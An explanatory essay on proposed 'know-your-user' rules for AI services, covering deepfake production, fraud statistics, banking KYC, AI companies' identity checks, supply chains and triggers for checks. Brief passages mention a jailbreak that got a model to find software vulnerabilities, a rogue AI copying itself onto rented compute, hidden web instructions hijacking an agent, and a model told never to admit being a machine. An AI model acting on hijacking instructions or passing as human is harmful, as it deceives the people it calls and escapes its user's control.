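# Know-your-user rules for AI services and the problem of impersonation

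## AI impersonation and the identity checks AI companies already make

A know-your-user rule is a proposed requirement for companies that offer AI services. When someone wants a service to speak or appear as a specific real person, an organisation, or a human rather than an AI, the company would have to establish who they are and what right they have to do this. The name is adapted from know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks and some other businesses to verify the identity of every account holder, however the account is used.

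The proposal responds to impersonation becoming easier and cheaper. Impersonation here means presenting output so that others attribute it to the wrong person, or to a human when a machine produced it. Faking a voice used to take a talented mimic, and faking a video took a studio. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) warned banks that generative AI had greatly reduced the resources needed to make such fakes, and that people often cannot tell them from the real thing.

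AI companies have started asking some of their customers for passports and selfies. Their stated concerns are hacking, under-age users and foreign access to powerful models. These have little to do with impersonation, so the checks only partly address it.

### How software copies a voice or a face

A convincing fake of this sort is commonly called a "deepfake". *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) defines deepfakes as media that AI did much to produce and that are plausible enough to create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. The definition covers a video in which a minister announces a resignation she never made, but not a photograph that has only been brightened.

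Suppose someone wants a recording of a finance director ordering a payment. Most production, by the account of Gazis and colleagues, runs through five stages:

1. The maker collects samples of the target. Interviews, livestreams and other public recordings will do.
2. Software standardises the material. With a face, it finds the head in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then crops and aligns the picture. With a voice, it trims silence and background noise.
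3. A model takes in the target's identity. Either it trains further on this one person, or it reduces the sample to an "embedding", a list of numbers that stands for what sets this speaker or face apart from others.
4. The model generates new sound or new frames, combining that identity with words or movements that the maker supplies.
5. The maker tidies up: blending edges, matching colours, removing noise and re-encoding the file, which also hides many of the traces that a detector would look for.

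Embeddings make it possible to imitate a voice from a short sample. A system that learns a voice from scratch needs a lot of recorded speech. A general model has already learnt from thousands of speakers how voices vary in pitch, timbre and accent, so the sample only has to show where one voice falls within that range. In 2023 Microsoft researchers demonstrated VALL-E, which needed three seconds of a stranger's speech.

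Once the model can imitate a voice, the maker can type a script for it to read aloud (text-to-speech) or talk into a microphone and have the model change the speaker while keeping the words (voice conversion). For video, a face swap puts one person's face onto footage of another and keeps the pose, lighting and background. Reenactment keeps the target's own face but makes it copy someone else's expressions, which researchers have long been able to do in real time. Lip-syncing changes little more than the mouth, to match new audio. Video is harder to fake than sound because the shape of the face, the light, and the movement of the eyes and lips must be consistent from frame to frame.

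The person being imitated takes no part in this process. The software processes another person's voice the same way as the uploader's own, unless the service adds a separate consent check, as some voice-cloning companies do.

### A person, an organisation, a human being

The fake finance director is an example of impersonating a real person, as is the "distress scam", in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble and begs for money at once. FinCEN describes both schemes and cites a February 2024 CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In each case, the fraudster copied the voice or face of a real person who could in principle have given or refused permission.

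Someone can impersonate an organisation without copying anyone's likeness. A message that claims to come from a tax office or a bank is convincing because of the institution's name, so a generic synthetic voice works as well as a cloned one. The user would need authority to speak for the institution, and proving that is different from proving a person's consent. Impersonating an organisation often also involves impersonating a person. A cloned executive, for example, is persuasive partly because executives can make commitments for their companies.

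AI can also pass for a human without imitating a particular person. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's latest internet crime report, criminals have used AI chat tools to run thousands of personalised conversations at once, each building trust over weeks or months before the theft. They also use AI to generate profiles and scripts for romance scams. The victim believes they are talking to a real person, but that person may not exist. If so, nobody's face or voice has been misused, and a rule based on consent would not cover the deception because there is nobody whose consent is needed.

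The FBI found applicants using fake voices and faces in online job interviews, often more to get into the employer's network than to earn the salary. These cases are hard to classify because the applicant might be using a stolen identity or an invented one, and the employer could not tell which from the interview.

### What the loss figures count

The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld, 22,364 complaints had an AI label, with losses of $893 million, out of more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. That is roughly 2 per cent of the complaints and 4 per cent of the losses. The table compares the AI-labelled losses that SecureWorld lists with the total losses for the same crimes. Two of the totals come from an IC3 brochure.

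| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses with an AI label | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.648 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3.046 billion | about 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment | about $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |

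Distress scams, which get most of the attention in discussions of voice cloning, account for a little over $5 million. Investment fraud makes up about 70% of the losses labelled as AI-related. Some of that fraud involved plain impersonation, through fake videos of celebrities, chief executives and financial figures endorsing the schemes, but some involved using chat software to gain victims' trust.

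IC3 treats "AI related" as a label rather than a type of crime. In the notes to its state tables, it explains that such labels describe the medium or tool used in an offence, are only for tracking, and can be selected only after another crime type has been chosen. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the national count as the number of complaints that contained references to AI. The count therefore depends on whether victims noticed the use of AI and thought it worth mentioning.

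Many victims will not have noticed anything wrong. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and 78 per cent of them did not know it. People who miss the fraud are unlikely to spot a synthetic voice used in it. SecureWorld therefore calls the $893 million a minimum.

For AI-enabled fraud in general that is probably right. For impersonation it is less clear, because the label may also cover complaints that involve no impersonation. Victims of a bogus fund that promises profits from an "AI trading" program, for example, have good reason to mention AI on the form. IC3 also recorded $797.9 million in losses to government impersonation and about $3 billion to business email compromise, where criminals typically pose as a company's leaders, suppliers or lawyers. These crimes, which depend on pretending to be someone else, account for about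 $3.8 billion in losses, but many of the culprits may have needed only a telephone or a hijacked email account. No official source has worked out how much of these losses a check at the AI service could have affected.

FinCEN, whose evidence comes from banks rather than victims, saw a rise from 2023 into 2024 in suspicious activity reports that mentioned suspected deepfakes. Its alert gives no total, but it asked banks to tag future reports with a common search term, which would make a count possible.

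### Know-your-customer rules in banking

Bank KYC has four parts. In identification, the bank collects the customer's claimed name, date of birth, address and official number. In verification, it checks those claims against evidence. FinCEN notes that American banks may ask for an unexpired government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph, such as a passport or driver's licence.

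Under US rules on customer due diligence, the bank must then understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile of the customer. For as long as the account is open, the bank monitors it for suspicious transactions, reports any it finds, and updates its information about the customer where the risk warrants it.

A florist who opens an account might tell the bank to expect card payments and bills from wholesalers. If a few weeks later the account is taking in large transfers from strangers and sending them to a gambling site within the hour, the bank can tell something is wrong by comparing the transfers with the account's stated purpose. The passport on file wouldn't help it notice this. FinCEN's list of warning signs for fake identities includes similar patterns, such as rapid transactions in a new account, withdrawals straight after deposits, and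 heavy payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges.

AI fakes weaken some of these parts more than others. Criminals have used AI to alter or invent identity documents and have opened accounts with them. FinCEN reports that banks often discover the forgery only when they review the account-opening documents again. It recommends live audio or video checks, but describes how fraudsters evade them, for instance by claiming repeated technical glitches or using webcam software that plays a prepared video. Transaction monitoring is less vulnerable, because a fake face doesn't hide where the money goes.

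### From bank accounts to computing power

Early proposals to apply KYC to AI were about access to computing power rather than cloned voices. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply KYC rules to companies that rent out the computing power for training AI models. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. The proposal responded to a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were.

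Egan and Heim saw cloud computing as easier to control than shipped chips, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time but nobody can recall one that has shipped. Providers also bill by the chip-hour, so they already know roughly how much computation each customer buys. Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations, high enough to leave ordinary customers unaffected. For customers above it, providers would gather information, check for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a government profile of high risk. The government could then require providers to refuse service to particular entities. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on all Chinese cloud access, which they expected to cost American firms business while China built or found its own supply.

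Almost none of this would affect impersonators. The paper lists persuasive deepfakes among the dangers of future models, but it covers the development of models and expressly sets aside large-scale deployment. Cloning a voice takes a finished model and very little computation, so a fraudster who did it would fall far below the scheme's threshold. One footnote does address a related risk, that a customer renting computing power could be a rogue AI system trying to copy itself. Egan and Heim want providers to guard against this by making sure that each customer is a legitimate legal entity.

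In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report those who trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its AI reporting requirement. The revocation did not by itself end the proposed identity checks, which rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but they do not seem to have become law since. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a review of the government's powers written in June 2026, mentions no finished cloud rule. It does mention that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export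 law, which suggests that such use was not yet adequately covered.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have voluntarily gone further. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that connect their own software to its models. An organisation can use some of the more advanced models and features once someone acting for it has shown a government-issued identity document. OpenAI has since made identity verification one route to fuller access for cybersecurity work, where defenders and attackers can make the same request.

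Anthropic followed in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes new checks for "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks. They must hold up a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, student cards and digital licences do not qualify. An outside contractor, Persona Identities, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The check at first covered only individuals. Anthropic later added one for organisations, which must give a legal name, an address and a registration number.

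Anthropic's revised privacy policy, in effect from July 8, 2026, allows it to ask users for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that this applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions.

Anthropic does not specify which capabilities trigger the prompt. Age was clearly one motive for the checks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5* traces the plan to a December 2025 announcement that the company would flag and deactivate accounts of users it suspected of being under 18. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page also listed being under age and having signed up from an unsupported country among the reasons it might ban an account after verification. The description of the checks does not mention cloning or imitating a person. A user who imitates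 someone may still break Anthropic's usage policy, and the company bans accounts for repeated violations, but only after the violations have occurred.

In banking terms, these checks cover the first two parts of KYC, identification and verification, along with some monitoring. Banks also ask what an account is for, but Anthropic's page includes no equivalent question.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

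Two months after Anthropic began its checks, the US government made the identity of the company's users a legal matter. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. From then on, Anthropic needed an individual licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg.

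Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any entity not incorporated there. The term includes a visiting student in Boston, and it included some Anthropic employees.

The passages that Bloomberg published include no requirement for identity checks. Lutnick prohibited an outcome and left Anthropic to work out how to prevent it. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

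Anthropic was already checking passports by then. It had published its new privacy policy on June 8, four days before the letter, which is evidence against some commentators' view that the policy was an attempt to satisfy the government. The existing check was also poorly suited to establishing nationality, because it covered only some users and accepted driver's licences, which generally do not establish citizenship. Identifying a business customer would not have been enough either, because half the staff of a properly registered American firm may be foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

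Commerce's power to do this is open to doubt. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Rozenshtein found the framework at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical, because someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work), so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released to them. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made the same argument, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

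The government lifted its restrictions on who could use Fable 5 without any new system for sorting users, and settled for a tighter limit on what anyone could get the model to do. The trouble had started when Amazon researchers used a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The commitments Anthropic published at the same time cover early government testing, sharing information about jailbreaks, joint research and a common industry standard, but not identity checks.

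### What a verified customer can still do

A person could pass every check described so far and still use an AI service to impersonate someone. For example, an American citizen with a genuine passport, a matching selfie and a working bank card could take forty seconds of his neighbour's voice from a wedding video and upload it to a voice-cloning service. He could then generate a plea for bail money in that voice and play it over the phone to the neighbour's mother.

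The service knows who its customer is and can give the police his name if they ask, which might have deterred a more cautious man. But it doesn't know that the voice he uploaded was his neighbour's, or whether the neighbour agreed, because it asked only about him.

With a business account, the provider may not have the user's name. A company that builds a calling app on another company's voice model can show its registration papers and one director's passport, then sell the app to thousands of people whom the model's provider has never heard of. The provider's customer is the company, but any of those people could be the user who picks the voice and writes the script for a call.

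## What "know your user" means and how it differs from "know your customer"

Know-your-customer checks would cover only the company that built the calling app, whereas a know-your-user rule covers the person who asks for the imitation. The service would have to refuse the request if it could not establish who that person was and what right they had to make it.

Whether a service must run a know-your-user check depends on how the person uses it. Someone who has a voice service read recipes aloud in a stock voice might never face a check, but would face one if they uploaded a recording of their boss to clone the voice.

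### Four questions about one piece of output

It is easy to run four questions together here:

1. Who holds the account?
2. Who is directing the system now?
3. Whose voice, face or name does the output borrow?
4. What is the output for?

KYC answers the first. A know-your-user rule asks the other three when the use calls for it.

The two kinds of rule overlap somewhat, because banks also ask what an account is for, but they ask about the account as a whole. A recording studio could truthfully tell a voice-cloning company that it makes audiobooks, and a year later one of the studio's employees could clone the managing director's voice. A know-your-user rule would require the company to ask about that particular clone.

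A service needs one check to identify who is directing the system and another to confirm that the owner of the voice agreed. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, accuses the text-to-speech company Speechify of failing at both. Users needed only an email address to sign up. To clone a voice, they had to read a script aloud and tick a box declaring their right to the voice, but the software accepted any words, and users could upload a file instead of reading. Testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech.

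The complaint lists these as two failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. If Speechify had kept a passport on file, it would have known who was cloning Biden's voice but would still have cloned it. A proper consent check would have blocked that clone, but a user with a fake name could still have used a consenting person's voice for a script that person had never seen.

When the output passes for an invented human, there is no real person being impersonated who could give consent. The people who hear it could agree to the pretence, but they would have to know about it, and then they would no longer be deceived. The service can still ask who is responsible for the output and why they are doing this. The least settled part of the definition is what would count as a "right" to pass a machine off as a human.

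### A cloned voice at the end of a supply chain

Banks mostly deal directly with the person who moves the money. Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* points out that AI models sit nearer the middle of the technology stack and are built into many other products, so the company that runs a model may never deal with the person directing it.

Suppose a lab sells access to a voice model, and a developer uses it to build an app that phones elderly people with reminders in a familiar voice. Tom subscribes, uploads a recording of his sister Anna, and has the app call their father. On Monday the voice tells the father to take his evening pills. On Friday it tells him that Anna has lost her bank card and needs his card number. Both calls involve the same account, user and voice, but they have different purposes.

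If neither company runs a consent check, this is roughly what each party knows:

| Question | The lab | The developer | The father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account? | The developer's company, and the person who verified it | Tom's email address, perhaps his payment card | Nothing |
| Who is directing the system? | At most, a coded identifier | Whoever logged in as Tom | He believes Anna is speaking |
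| Whose voice is it? | An unnamed sample | An unnamed sample, perhaps with a ticked box | He believes it is Anna's own |
| What is the output for? | The script, if the lab screens it | The script and the number dialled | Whatever the voice tells him |

The lab knows the developer best. OpenAI, for example, accepts each government identity document for only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). That makes it harder for one person to act as the verified contact for several companies, but OpenAI learns nothing about Tom from it.

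Tom's name does not reach the lab, partly by design. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request, a string that stands for one end user. To protect privacy, developers should create it by hashing the user's email address or username, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. The identifiers are optional and do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so OpenAI can connect Tom's requests only if the developer keeps sending the same string.

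The lab can use such a string to act against a person it cannot name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company can block an identifier completely after a high-confidence policy violation. Developers have a reason to send identifiers, at least in cybersecurity cases, because without them OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation over one user's suspicious traffic.

Tom could still return with a new email address unless the developer knew more about him. Under the heading "Know your customer", OpenAI advises developers to make users log in and notes that requiring a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further. The heading is accurate for the developer, because Tom is the developer's customer, but he is only a user to the lab.

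Nobody in the chain knows whether Anna agreed, because neither company asked. A consent check would partly answer this. To clone a voice from a recording, OpenAI requires a second recording in which the same speaker reads a fixed sentence agreeing to have a synthetic voice model made. Microsoft has speakers state their name and the company that will use the voice. Neither statement covers what the voice will say or who will write the words. If Anna had recorded one for the pill reminders, the same recording would have served for Friday's call.

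OpenAI also restricts this kind of cloning to eligible customers and limits each organisation to 20 voices. An app that clones a relative's voice for each subscriber would need far more, so the developer in this example would have had to find a more permissive lab.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of such a chain. They explain that a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. They suggest KYC as one way to extend the horizon, since it could help AI providers learn their customers' purposes. But they caution that KYC and monitoring for misuse give a view of only one or two steps. Tom is two steps from the lab, and he would be three steps away if the developer sold the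 app to a chain of care homes, which then offered it to families.

Companies also withhold information from each other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) mostly blames commercial confidentiality for the failure to share knowledge of risks. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a language-model supply chain can see only the instructions it has added itself. The developer of the calling app might have instructed the model, without Tom's knowledge, never to admit to being a machine. Tom and the developer would then both be directing the call.

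Outsiders also have trouble seeing the far end of the chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their coverage is densest around the large model providers, and public documents leave out private deals, so such a map is likely to miss a small calling-app company.

The developer is the only one of the two companies that can ask Tom anything. If only the lab had a know-your-user duty, it would have to meet that duty through the developer, either by contractually requiring the check or by building it into the voice service so that no app could skip it.

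### Google DeepMind's version for dangerous capabilities

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly separates checks on the use from checks on the user. It addresses who should get access to a model with "dual-use" capabilities, which can do serious harm as well as good.

A "use case policy" would set out which intended uses deserve access. The lab might ask for a written statement of intended use, much as many universities review the protocols of researchers who do dual-use work. It might then monitor whether the user's queries match the statement. A "user policy" would deal with identity and trustworthiness. As in KYC, the lab could ask for government ID and check lists of known terrorists. It could also look at the user's past queries.

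Shah and colleagues describe a permission check that runs only when someone tries to use a risky capability. A lab could then offer the full model widely and vet only the people who try to use that capability. A know-your-user check would be triggered in much the same way.

DeepMind's scheme does not address impersonation and would need changing to do so. A lab can reasonably let a security researcher carry on once she has passed this kind of review, but permission to use one person's voice does not cover anyone else's. An audiobook publisher with a spotless record may clone the voices of only those narrators who agreed to it, so the service has to check for permission again with each new voice. The scheme also has no role for a person like Anna, who is neither the lab nor the user but whose agreement decides whether the use is legitimate.

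### Other things called "know your user"

"Know your user" does not seem to have an agreed meaning in AI policy. Fareed (2025), writing for the identity-verification company Shufti in *Know Your User*, uses it to mean continuous checking of everyone on a service. The company would inspect people's documents and faces, then keep monitoring their login locations, devices and clicks for as long as they used the service. Fareed presents this as a way to personalise a service as well as to catch fraud. This differs from a rule that applies to people only once they ask to imitate someone.

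*An Agentic Software Framework for Data Governance under DPDP* (2026), which concerns India's data protection law, uses "know your user" as the name for software that scores people who request data. The software bases the score on the requester's email address and stated purpose, but does not verify the purpose. In the paper's example, a university address gets a high score, a stated purpose of "self use" gets a moderate one, and the overall score is moderate.

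### Age checks, labels and bot disclosure

An age check establishes only whether the user is old enough. If Tom is forty, he passes it regardless of what he does with his sister's voice.

Labels such as watermarks and provenance records accompany the output and can show that AI made a recording. A label on Friday's call might have saved the father's money if he had noticed it, but it would not have told him whether Anna had approved the message. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the European Union's AI Act should have rules on identity verification but does not.

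Bot disclosure rules, such as the one in the AI Act, require a machine to identify itself as a machine. But Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems* that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one. They may also not know who is behind it.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Chan and colleagues propose giving AI systems their own IDs. Each ID would belong to one "instance", roughly a single chat session, and would carry information such as safety certifications or past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the plane's maintenance history. An AI ID need not reveal the user, just as a tail number doesn't reveal who chartered the plane. They treat the user's identity as optional information for high-stakes settings, and suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see it.

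*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) comes closer to addressing who is directing the system. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties everything an AI does to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another so the law can penalise the right one. The paper likens thin identity to KYC. Thin identity would let an investigator trace Friday's call to Tom, but it would not establish whether Anna had agreed.

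*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) uses a further variation, "Know Your Agent", for software agents that make payments. A firm should know who operates an agent, which model it runs on, how much it may transfer and how to revoke its authority. One of the paper's principles, "capability is not authority", also applies to voice cloning, because a model may be able to speak as Anna without anyone having the right to make it do so. But in the paper this authority comes from the agent's operator, while authority to use a cloned voice often has to come from a third person.

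### An agent that telephones in its owner's name

Suppose Ruth gives an AI agent access to her email and a clone of her voice, then asks it to move a dentist's appointment. The agent sends an email signed "Ruth". When nobody replies, it rings the surgery in her voice.

The email arguably comes from Ruth, as a letter would if her assistant typed it on her instructions. But the receptionist who takes the call thinks she is talking to a human, and passing a machine off as a human counts as impersonation even when the owner of the voice agrees to it, so a know-your-user rule applies. The service has little to check, because Ruth holds the account, directs the agent and owns the voice. A consent check made when she set up the clone would cover most of that.

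Even though Ruth gave the agent permission, the receptionist still thinks a human is calling. Bot disclosure would correct this, because an agent that starts the call by saying it is an AI calling for Ruth doesn't pass for her or any other human.

The agent still claims to act for Ruth, and that claim could be false. *Personhood credentials* (2024) warns of agents that openly present themselves as AI but pretend to represent a user who does not exist. The paper defines impersonation as taking on the likeness of a particular person, so its definition excludes these agents. A know-your-user rule has to cover more than likeness. An agent that falsely claims to speak for the real Ruth is impersonating her, whatever voice it uses, because the surgery will attribute the message to her. If Ruth is invented, there is no one to ask for consent, and the service can uncover the lie only by finding out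 who is directing the agent. The paper's remedy is verified delegation, which would let an agent prove that it acts for a real person.

Ruth's permission also has limits. She asked the agent to call a dentist, but it might go on to call her bank, or a web page with hidden instructions might hijack it. Her consent recording would still be valid, but she would no longer be directing the call. A know-your-user rule therefore has to require checks on who is currently directing the system, not just a check on the day Ruth signed up.

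Knowing the user gets harder when agents delegate. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who asks an assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because some part of this group has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can work out which part. For a user's permission to mean anything in such a chain, each agent would have to pass on the user's instructions and their limits along with the task.

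### What each rule adds to the other

KYC alone would let Tom's Friday call through, because every company in the chain could identify its own customer perfectly and still have no reason to ask about Anna.

A know-your-user rule without KYC has a different weakness. It works only when the service recognises that someone is imitating a person. For instance, a check tied to uploaded recordings misses voices that a user builds some other way. OpenAI lets all its API customers create a voice from a written description of its accent, pitch and roughness, with no consent recording. It tells them not to ask for a named person. Someone who patiently described an aunt's voice without naming her might get a passable likeness without any consent check. If the service had never identified its customer, it would have no name to give the police.

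Checks on authority also depend on identity. A company cannot rely on a signed letter that allows Tom to use Anna's voice unless it can tell that it is dealing with Tom. Some dangers involve no imitation. Egan and Heim worried about Chinese companies renting restricted chips, but those companies were not pretending to be anyone, so a provider following a know-your-user rule would have nothing to ask them.

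A service could in principle wait to identify a customer until that customer asked to imitate somebody, then check identity and authority together. Identifying everyone in advance would add little protection against impersonation if the service rarely missed such requests. But if it often missed them, customer records might be the only way to trace an impersonator, and each company involved would need to have identified its own customer. To trace the impersonation from the father's telephone back to Tom, the lab would have to know the developer, and the developer would have to know Tom.

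## Which uses should trigger an identity check

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, mention a high-school athletic director who used a clone of the principal's voice to fabricate racist statements. Under a know-your-user rule, the cloning service should have asked who he was and whether the principal had agreed. But it would first have had to detect that he was imitating someone else, and it may have received only a recording and a script.

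At least seven features of a use could trigger an identity check: the output imitates an identifiable person, it is realistic, the person has not consented, the user intends to deceive, the exchange is live, many people will receive the output, and it asks for money or votes.

Different parties see different evidence of an impersonation, at different times. An AI service has the voice or picture sample, and usually the script, before it generates anything. A social network or telephone company handles the result later and often cannot tell how it was made. The recipient has only the finished voice or picture. A court can question everyone involved, but only after the harm is done.

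### Harms from cloned voices

Sharma and colleagues have published a detailed classification of what can go wrong with cloned voices. They drew on 569 incidents from AI incident databases and US complaint records, 1,067 reports from people in the United States (among them voice actors, internet personalities and political staff) and 2,221 Reddit discussions. From these they identified 82 specific risks in six groups:

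- privacy, safety and data protection
- authentication, cybersecurity and espionage
- the integrity and authenticity of information
- individual rights, labour and commercial integrity
- platform governance
- psychological and social harm

The classification includes risks that people anticipated as well as ones they had encountered, so it shows the range of harms but not how common each one is. Some of these harms do not require anyone to be fooled, so a trigger based only on deception would miss them. For example, a publisher that clones a narrator's voice to avoid paying her for a second book harms her even if the credits say the voice is synthetic.

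### An identifiable person, realistically imitated

A request to copy a person's likeness is the most concrete trigger for an identity check. To clone a voice from a recording, for example, the user has to supply the recording. The service therefore knows it is about to copy somebody before it generates any audio, and it doesn't need to guess the user's motives.

A company would find it much harder to tell whose voice it is. The whole school could recognise the principal, but a cloning company would have had nothing to compare the sample with. A company can keep a list of celebrities and politicians and refuse voices that closely match theirs, which protects people who are already famous. To protect everyone else, it has to treat any uploaded voice as belonging to someone who might object. That would also stop podcasters who clone their own voices to fix a mistake in an episode, and it would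 still miss impersonation that uses no one's likeness, such as a caller who uses a stock voice and pretends to be from the tax office.

Adding a realism condition would exempt puppets, cartoons and crude caricature. The service can assess realism once the output exists, and can often predict it from the type of product. People buy voice-cloning tools because they sound real, so the condition would exempt few of these tools' outputs. Realism also depends on the listener and the channel, so a clone that sounds metallic through headphones might convince a frightened parent on a bad phone line.

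### Consent and intent

Many imitations are wrong because the person imitated did not consent, but lack of consent is a circular trigger for an identity check. A service can only find out whether consent is missing by asking for evidence, and asking already starts the check. It therefore works better to establish consent during the check than to use its absence as the trigger.

China has a less burdensome rule. Services there must remind users to get a person's informed and express consent before altering that person's face or voice, according to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026). Everyone who opens the editing tool gets the reminder, but the athletic director could have clicked past it.

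Some legitimate uses would also fail a consent test. Few politicians would consent to being parodied, and a documentary maker who reconstructs a fraudster's phone call is unlikely to get the fraudster's permission.

Intent to deceive is closest to what most people mean by impersonation, and it can distinguish a forger from a comedian who uses the same voice and words. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of 409 laws and policies on online information (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), similarly calls false information "misinformation" when people share it without malice and "disinformation" when they spread it to deceive.

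Only the user knows at the time whether they intend to deceive the listener, though, and someone who does will presumably lie to the service as well. The service can look for signs of that intent, such as an instruction never to admit that the caller is a machine.

According to DLA Piper, Italy made it a crime in September 2025 to spread AI-made images, video or audio without consent if the material could deceive people about its authenticity and causes unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison. A judge can assess both the potential to deceive and the harm afterwards, but when a service decides whether to generate the material, it can estimate only the first because the harm has not happened yet.

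### Live calls, large audiences, money and votes

A live call gives the listener little time to think or ring back, which is a good reason to treat it as riskier than a recording. Providers can tell which speech is generated live if they sell real-time speech separately from finished files. But a fraudster can generate a few sentences in advance and play them into an ordinary call, and the fake remarks by the principal needed no live exchange. Requiring a check for live use would also affect people who speak through a synthetic voice because of illness, and people whose conferencing software translates them in their own voice.

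Platforms can see how many people a file reaches, but the AI service seldom can, because the same file can go to one person or to a million. Audience size is also a poor indicator of whether a use is deceptive. Tom's Friday call in Anna's voice reached one person, while a properly licensed film might reach millions. The number of recipients indicates how much damage a deception could do, so it is more useful for deciding how thorough a check should be than whether to run one.

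A request for money or votes is the trigger closest to the harm itself. A service that screens scripts can spot one before it generates the speech, and most honest users would never set it off. This trigger would have missed the athletic director, whose recording didn't need to ask for anything. It would also miss romance fraud in which the fraudster uses a cloned voice to win the victim's trust over several weeks but asks for money separately by text message. And it would flag a charity appeal that a celebrity had willingly recorded.

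Uses that involve votes are harder to define than uses that involve money. heise's *AI Transparency* reported that a May 2026 draft of EU guidance would require labels on privately made content that "can influence political opinion" once someone shares it on social platforms. That wording covers far more than a fake candidate asking for support, and can include a joke about a minister's expenses.

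### What counts as a "deep fake" in the EU

The EU AI Act's definition of a deep fake could serve as a trigger for identity checks, although the Act itself requires only disclosure for such content. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

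The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each part of this definition. The resemblance must be "appreciable" but need not be exact. "Existing" also covers what could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented person qualifies, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Whether content falsely appears authentic is an objective question. The answer depends on the setting and the foreseeable audience, including children, elderly people and others who may be easier to mislead, but not on intent to deceive.

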